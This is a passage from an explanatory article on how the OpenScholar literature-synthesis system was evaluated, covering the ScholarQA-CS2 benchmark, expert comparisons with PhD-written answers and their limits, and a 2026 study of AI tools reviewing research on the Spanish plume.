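Asai and colleagues also name the benchmark's age and size as limits. The experts' lists leave out anything published since they were written, so a system gets no credit for reporting a later discovery. The team asks other researchers to exclude newer papers when they use the benchmark. It also warns that a set of about 100 questions can reflect the interests of the few people who wrote it.

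### How ScholarQA-CS became ScholarQA-CS2

Ai2 turned the computer science questions into a new test, ScholarQA-CS2. It is part of AstaBench, a suite of more than 2,400 problems for AI systems that help with research, from finding papers to running experiments. Several OpenScholar authors worked on AstaBench.

Bragg and colleagues changed almost every part of the test:

| | ScholarQA-CS | ScholarQA-CS2 |
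|---|---|---|
| Questions | 100 from experts | 100 from users of OpenScholar's public demo |
| Source of ingredients | Experts' lists | Answers from ten AI systems and models |
| Score | 60% ingredients, 40% general qualities | Average of coverage, relevance, citation recall and citation precision |
| Judge | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Papers allowed | No enforced limit | Only those from before May 2025, in AstaBench's own search tools |

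To make the new lists, a language model extracts the important points from all ten sets of answers, merges those that mean the same thing and labels each as critical or valuable. Critical points count double. Making the lists this way reduces the influence of one expert's taste and removes most of the cost. But the lists can contain only what some AI system has already written, so a better system gets no credit for finding a decisive paper that all ten missed.

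The old questions remain in use as practice material for developers, with new lists made in the same way.

Citations now supply half of the score, so an answer without any gets at most 50. A citation earns full credit only if the system also provides a supporting quote. Without quotes, citations earn half credit, which limits the total to 75. Scoring doesn't involve checking whether the cited paper exists or whether the quote appears in it, so ScholarQA-CS2 doesn't directly measure invented references, the problem that OpenScholar was built to solve. Because of these missing checks, Bragg and colleagues discarded the quotes of systems that had no access to real papers.

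To see whether the scores match people's opinions, Bragg and colleagues had experts rank answers from six systems, three at a time. They report a Kendall correlation of 0.47 between the experts' ranking of the systems and the ranking by score. This measure is the share of pairs of systems that the two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Six systems form 15 pairs, so 0.47 means the rankings agreed on 11 pairs and disagreed on 4.

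Three of the four disagreements involved Elicit, a commercial research assistant that scored well but the experts consistently disliked. Without Elicit, the score and the experts agree on 9 of 10 pairs, a correlation of 0.80. Excluding Elicit is a generous test of the score, though, because a future system might share whatever the experts disliked about it. For single questions where the experts had a clear favourite, the score agreed with them 68% of the time.

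### Current systems on ScholarQA-CS2

OpenScholar-8B is now near the bottom. These are some of the results that Bragg and colleagues published in 2025:

| System | Language model | Score | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA with tables | o3 | 88.7 | $2.93 |
| ScholarQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.7 | $0.13 |
| Elicit | not stated | 85.5 | not stated |
| ReAct, a simple general agent | GPT-5 | 79.8 | $0.37 |
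| OpenAI Deep Research | o3 and o4-mini versions | 79.4 | $1.80 |
| ScholarQA | GPT-4o mini | 78.5 | $0.01 |
| OpenSciLM | OpenScholar-8B | 58.0 | $0.004 |
| ReAct | GPT-4o | 53.3 | $0.10 |

OpenScholar-8B was the cheapest system in the table, and it beat an agent that used the much larger GPT-4o and cost 25 times as much. But ScholarQA running on GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, scored 20 points higher than OpenScholar-8B for about one cent, so newer or larger models don't fully explain the gap. ScholarQA extracts quotes before it writes, and the test rewards quotes. Bragg and colleagues attribute the top systems' lead to their citation scores.

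Later open models of the same size, DR Tulu and AstaBrief, closed the gap. Ai2 built both models, ScholarQA and the test, so the three systems' high scores may partly reflect a shared idea of what a good report looks like.

General-purpose models have also improved. In April 2026, Ai2's *AstaBench update* reported that, among the newly tested systems, GPT-5.5 narrowly led the best Claude model in literature understanding, the category that includes ScholarQA-CS2. The top scores in this category had risen only moderately since 2025. The post gives no separate figures for ScholarQA-CS2 and doesn't cover models released later in the year. Ai2 also had to replace the judge model, which Google had retired, and says that the new one gives comparable scores.

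The best systems score in the high 80s on ScholarQA-CS2, with margins of error of one or two points, so the test can no longer distinguish well between them. Other tests in the category leave far more room for improvement. On PaperFindingBench, where systems must find all the papers that match a description, the best system in Bragg and colleagues' results scored 39.7.

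## How experts compared the answers with human ones

Automatic scores don't measure whether scientists prefer OpenScholar's answers to those written by other scientists, so Asai and colleagues had experts compare the two side by side. They used the 108 questions in ScholarQA-Multi, which cover computer science, physics and biomedicine.

Twelve doctoral students and postdocs at American research institutions wrote the questions and the human answers. Each had at least three years of research experience and several publications. They could use Google, Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar, but not language models. They timed themselves, averaging 56 minutes per answer overall and more than an hour in physics.

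OpenScholar-GPT-4o, OpenScholar-8B and GPT-4o without retrieval answered the same questions. Sixteen judges then compared each system's answer with the human one. Twelve had also written answers, but nobody judged answers to their own questions. The team hid where the answers came from and shuffled their order, though a judge who had written several answers could probably recognise some of the machine ones by their style.

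For each pair, the judge rated both answers from 1 to 5 for organisation, coverage, relevance and usefulness, then chose one or declared a tie. Each comparison took about five minutes. A human answer and one from OpenScholar-GPT-4o total about 1,000 words, which take roughly four minutes to read, so the judges had almost no time to open the cited papers.

One to three judges compared each pair of answers. Their agreement was 0.68, or 0.70 with a looser treatment of ties. If these figures are the share of pairs on which two judges agreed, the judges disagreed on almost a third. Judges who chose at random, but gave each verdict as often as the real judges did, would have agreed about 42% of the time. The averages are therefore much more reliable than the verdict on any one question.

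### Wins, ties and losses

| System | Judges preferred the system | Tie | Judges preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 70.0% | 6.8% | 23.2% |
| OpenScholar-8B | 50.8% | 12.3% | 36.9% |
| GPT-4o alone | 31.9% | 13.8% | 54.2% |

Judges preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer 51% of the time and the human answer 37% of the time, with the rest ties. If each question counts once, the margin of error on this 14-point lead is about 17 points either way, so the lead could be due to chance. OpenScholar-GPT-4o's lead of 47 points is far too large to be due to chance.

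The most informative comparison is between the first and last rows, because both systems use GPT-4o. The model clearly lost to the human writers without the pipeline but clearly beat them with it.

The next table gives the average ratings, with the difference from the human answers in brackets. "Useful" is the share of answers that got a 4 or 5 for usefulness.

| System | Coverage | Organisation | Relevance | Useful |
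|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 4.38 (+0.9) | 4.47 (+0.8) | 4.30 (0.0) | 80.0% (+22.5) |
| OpenScholar-8B | 4.30 (+0.7) | 3.82 (−0.3) | 4.00 (−0.4) | 72.1% (+8.7) |
| GPT-4o alone | 4.06 (−0.2) | 4.63 (+0.4) | 4.50 (−0.1) | 69.7% (−13.9) |

Coverage seems to have mattered most to the judges. OpenScholar-8B's answers were less organised and less relevant than the human ones, but they covered more, and judges preferred them more often than not. GPT-4o without OpenScholar wrote better-organised answers than the humans but covered slightly less, and judges preferred the human answers more often. Asai and colleagues analysed 59 written explanations of the judges' preferences, and found coverage cited as a reason in 29%, relevance in 23% and organisation in 12%.

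The rating instructions may have favored the machine-written answers. Only answers that raised important points beyond those in the question could get the top score for coverage, so a short answer that dealt only with what the user asked could lose marks.

The judges' ratings of the human answers can be worked out from the differences in brackets. The human answers were the same in all three comparisons, but judges found 84% of them useful next to GPT-4o's answers, 63% next to OpenScholar-8B's and 58% next to OpenScholar-GPT-4o's. The human answers' average score for coverage fell from about 4.3 to 3.5. Different judges may account for some of this, but most likely they rated each answer partly against the one beside it. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to how good an answer was by itself. The 80% for OpenScholar-GPT-4o might have been lower if the human answers had been longer and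 more thorough.

### How to cool a nanoparticle

One physics question was about how to cool the centre-of-mass motion of levitated nanoparticles. Physicists can levitate these tiny particles in a vacuum with a laser beam. Cooling a particle's centre-of-mass motion means reducing how much the whole particle jitters, ideally to the minimum that quantum mechanics allows.

The human answer described three methods of cooling a particle held in a laser trap. In feedback cooling, the experimenter tracks the particle's position, works out its velocity and uses light to push against the motion. The answer cited a 2011 experiment that reached 1.5 thousandths of a degree above absolute zero. The second method puts the particle in an optical cavity, which favours scattered light that carries energy away. The third moves the trap to slow the particle, and may make it easier to cool several particles at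 once.

OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer also covered cavities and feedback. It added a method in which electrodes push on a charged particle while a machine learning algorithm adjusts the controls, and it discussed the strengths and drawbacks of the approaches.

| Answer | Organisation | Coverage | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| OpenScholar-GPT-4o | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The totals are equal, and the judge preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answer because it had more detail. But the judge wrote that its citations were "not well chosen". Some were theoretical papers cited for experimental techniques, and some weren't the most representative in the field. On feedback cooling, for example, the human cited the 2011 experiment, while OpenScholar-GPT-4o cited a paper on the theory of cavity cooling and another from 2021.

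This judge noticed the weak citations and still gave the answer full marks for coverage, although the instructions for that rating mention representative papers.

In another case, the judge seems to have missed a serious error. The question was about the latest work on using auto-regressive language models, which process text from left to right, as retrievers. It was also about how these models compare with bidirectional encoders, which use the words on both sides. OpenScholar-8B's answer got 5 out of 5 on all three ratings. Yet it gives three different values for the bidirectional method's "ranking loss" on a single dataset (0.0167, 0.0131 and 0.0156). Its main example of an auto-regressive model, ERNIE-Search, uses bidirectional encoders.

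The human answer covered newer models that fit the question and scored 3 for coverage. The judge acknowledged that the human answer was more up to date but slightly preferred the machine's answer as more comprehensive and better suited to novices, who are also the readers least likely to spot the mistakes.

A third judge gave a human answer about synthetic training data 2 out of 5 for coverage, saying it discussed only two or three papers, although it cited six. The judge preferred OpenScholar-8B's answer, in which two of the first five items on the list are the same paper.

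Judges sometimes rejected a detailed answer. When one question asked for recent experiments on the Casimir force, OpenScholar-GPT-4o got full marks for coverage but lost because the experiments it described were too old. Many of the papers it cited were from 2006 to 2012, while the human writer cited work from 2017, 2019 and 2021. The datastore used in the tests ran to January 2023, so its cut-off date doesn't explain why the newer work was missing.

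These pairs are among the few that Asai and colleagues published in full or in part, and they may not be typical. But they support the team's warning that judges may not have checked facts and citations carefully.

### Whether longer answers win

People often prefer longer answers, and OpenScholar's were much longer than the human ones. According to the preprint, the human answers averaged 290 words and those from GPT-4o alone averaged 281. OpenScholar-8B's answers were twice as long as the human ones, and OpenScholar-GPT-4o's were almost two and a half times as long.

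The only system that lost to the human answers was also the only one whose answers were about as short. This result is equally consistent with retrieval improving answers and with judges preferring longer ones.

The published paper seems to give different lengths. Times Higher Education reports averages of 1,447 and 706 words for the two OpenScholar versions and 424 for the human answers, but doesn't make clear which version wrote the longer answers. The preference rates are the same in both accounts, so the judges presumably saw the same answers. Counting tokens instead of words wouldn't explain the change, because it would have raised all the figures by roughly the same proportion. In both accounts, OpenScholar's answers were considerably longer than the human ones.

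To test the objection, Asai and colleagues picked 50 of the questions at random and had GPT-4o summarise OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers in under 300 words. The summaries averaged 333 words, which was over the limit and about 15% longer than the human answers. Judges then compared them with the human answers in the same way as before.

| OpenScholar-GPT-4o's answers | Average length | Preferred or tied | Organisation | Coverage | Relevance |
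|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 716 words | 76.8% | 4.47 | 4.38 | 4.30 |
| Shortened | 333 words | 75% | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Cutting the answers by more than half hardly changed the result, which is good evidence that judges weren't simply choosing the longer text. Ratings for coverage and relevance even went up slightly, perhaps because the shortened answers kept the main points and dropped the digressions.

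The 75% combines wins and ties, so it would stay the same if some wins had become ties. With 50 questions, the margin of error is about 12 points either way. The team also didn't shorten the answers from OpenScholar-8B, which had a much smaller lead and could have lost it more easily.

A long answer that has been shortened isn't quite the same as one written short from the start. OpenScholar-GPT-4o first collected enough material for 700 words and then kept the best of it, but the human writers may not have worked that way. The opposite test would be to give the human writers more time and ask them for 700 words. Judges often remarked that both the human answers and the shortened ones needed more detail, so longer human answers might have done better.

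### Claims that OpenScholar beats PhDs

Times Higher Education reported the study under the headline "New chatbot 'outperforms PhDs on literature reviews'". The journal's press release on Nature Asia was more carefully worded, but it presented the results of two systems as a range for one, saying that OpenScholar's answers were more helpful than the experts' "around 50% to 70% of the time". The University of Washington gave the two figures separately and explained that the 70% came from combining the pipeline with GPT-4o, a much bigger model.

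The headline is also misleading about the task. A literature review for a thesis or a journal can take months, and its author has to decide which studies to trust and what they mean together. The human writers in this study spent about an hour on each answer of roughly 300 words, often to a narrow question. The judges didn't rate either side's answers on accuracy or quality of reasoning.

The comparison shows only that researchers who spent five minutes reading two short answers usually preferred OpenScholar-GPT-4o's to one that a colleague had written in an hour. That is still impressive, especially since the system took a minute and a half. The result matters more to someone who wants a quick overview before reading the papers than to someone who intends to rely on the answer.

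Asai and colleagues say they don't claim that such systems can fully automate the synthesis of scientific literature, and the press release and Times Higher Education both repeat this. Ai2's announcement of the *Nature* paper doesn't mention beating experts. The preprint makes stronger claims in places, including one of "superiority over human experts in five domains".

The study also compares people with systems from 2024. Turner pointed out in May 2026 that the paper's tests don't include newer models or commercial research tools such as Gemini Deep Research.

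### A test against a published review

*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, a November 2026 study, comes closer to testing a real literature review. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues started from a review that Schultz and others had published on the Spanish plume, a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. That review covers 102 articles, of which 18 discuss the plume in substance and 84 mention it in passing.

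Al Kalbani and colleagues tested six general-purpose AI tools in July and August 2026, but not OpenScholar. They note that they didn't compare the results with specialised systems like it.

Five of the tools searched for articles that contain the exact phrase "Spanish plume". Two of these, Codex and Claude Code, are coding agents that run on the user's computer. They searched once without a university library login and once with one.

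| Tool | Articles found without library login | With login |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | 42 | 82 |
| ChatGPT Deep Research | 40 | not tested |
| Gemini Deep Research | 16 | not tested |
| Claude Code | 15 | 79 |
| Claude's web interface | 7 | not tested |

The first column is only a rough ranking, because the team didn't fully control the login and browser settings in those runs. Gemini also reported 19 more articles without naming them. But logging in clearly had an effect, since Claude Code found five times as many articles with library access, using the same model and prompt.

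Subscriptions and blocks on automated requests both kept the agents from finding articles. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but without the login, Claude Code found none of the 11 in the collection because the society's website blocked its automated requests. Codex got through and found eight. Logging in also got the agents past some of these blocks, so the test can't separate the effect of subscription access from the effect of getting past blocks.

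OpenScholar avoids blocked websites when it searches its own datastore, but it would probably have trouble with this task too. Its datastore has at most the abstract of a paywalled article, and passing mentions are usually in the body. Most questions don't require every article that uses a phrase, so a low count doesn't necessarily mean a bad answer. Missing articles matter more for a complete review.

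Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave all 102 articles to Codex, Claude Code and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from documents its user uploads. Each tool first had to sort the articles into substantial ones and passing mentions. All three recognised the 18 substantial ones but also labelled 40% to 79% of the passing mentions as substantial. OpenScholar has a similar weakness when it cites a paper that only mentions a method.

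Each tool then wrote a synthesis on ten themes, such as where the air in the plume comes from and what researchers still disagree about. Two experts scored the texts from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written them. Reviewer A was the lead author of the published review, and reviewer B was a storm researcher who hadn't worked on it.

| Tool | Words | Articles cited | Reviewer A's average | Reviewer B's average |
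|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 7,480 | 79 | 4.32 | 2.82 |
| NotebookLM | 3,624 | 41 | 3.68 | 2.78 |
| Codex | 3,919 | 27 | 3.34 | 2.92 |

Reviewer A clearly preferred the longest text, while reviewer B saw little difference between the three. The two gave the same score in only 24% of all their ratings. Neither length nor the number of citations predicted both reviewers' scores, but three texts are too few to settle whether length matters.

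The reviewers agreed more about the texts' weaknesses. For every tool, both rated accuracy higher than insight. Reviewer B gave accuracy 3.6 to 3.8 and insight 2.3 to 2.5, and described one text as "just a summary without any insights". The prompt may partly explain the low insight scores, since it contained strict rules against unsupported claims and no request for interpretation. All three tools also overstated how much researchers agree, although the prompt explicitly prohibited this.

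The results don't contradict the OpenScholar study, because Al Kalbani and colleagues didn't compare the machine-written texts with a human one. A doctoral student given an hour might have scored no better. The Al Kalbani study also covers one topic, with one run of each tool. But its reviewers judged accuracy and insight directly, and one of them knew all 102 articles and checked many of the quotations against the originals.

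That knowledge exposed errors that a reader would almost certainly miss in a five-minute comparison. One synthesis described the plume as a warm, moist layer of air. The original 1968 definition was warm, dry air above a moist layer, but several later articles get this wrong, and the tool repeated their mistake.
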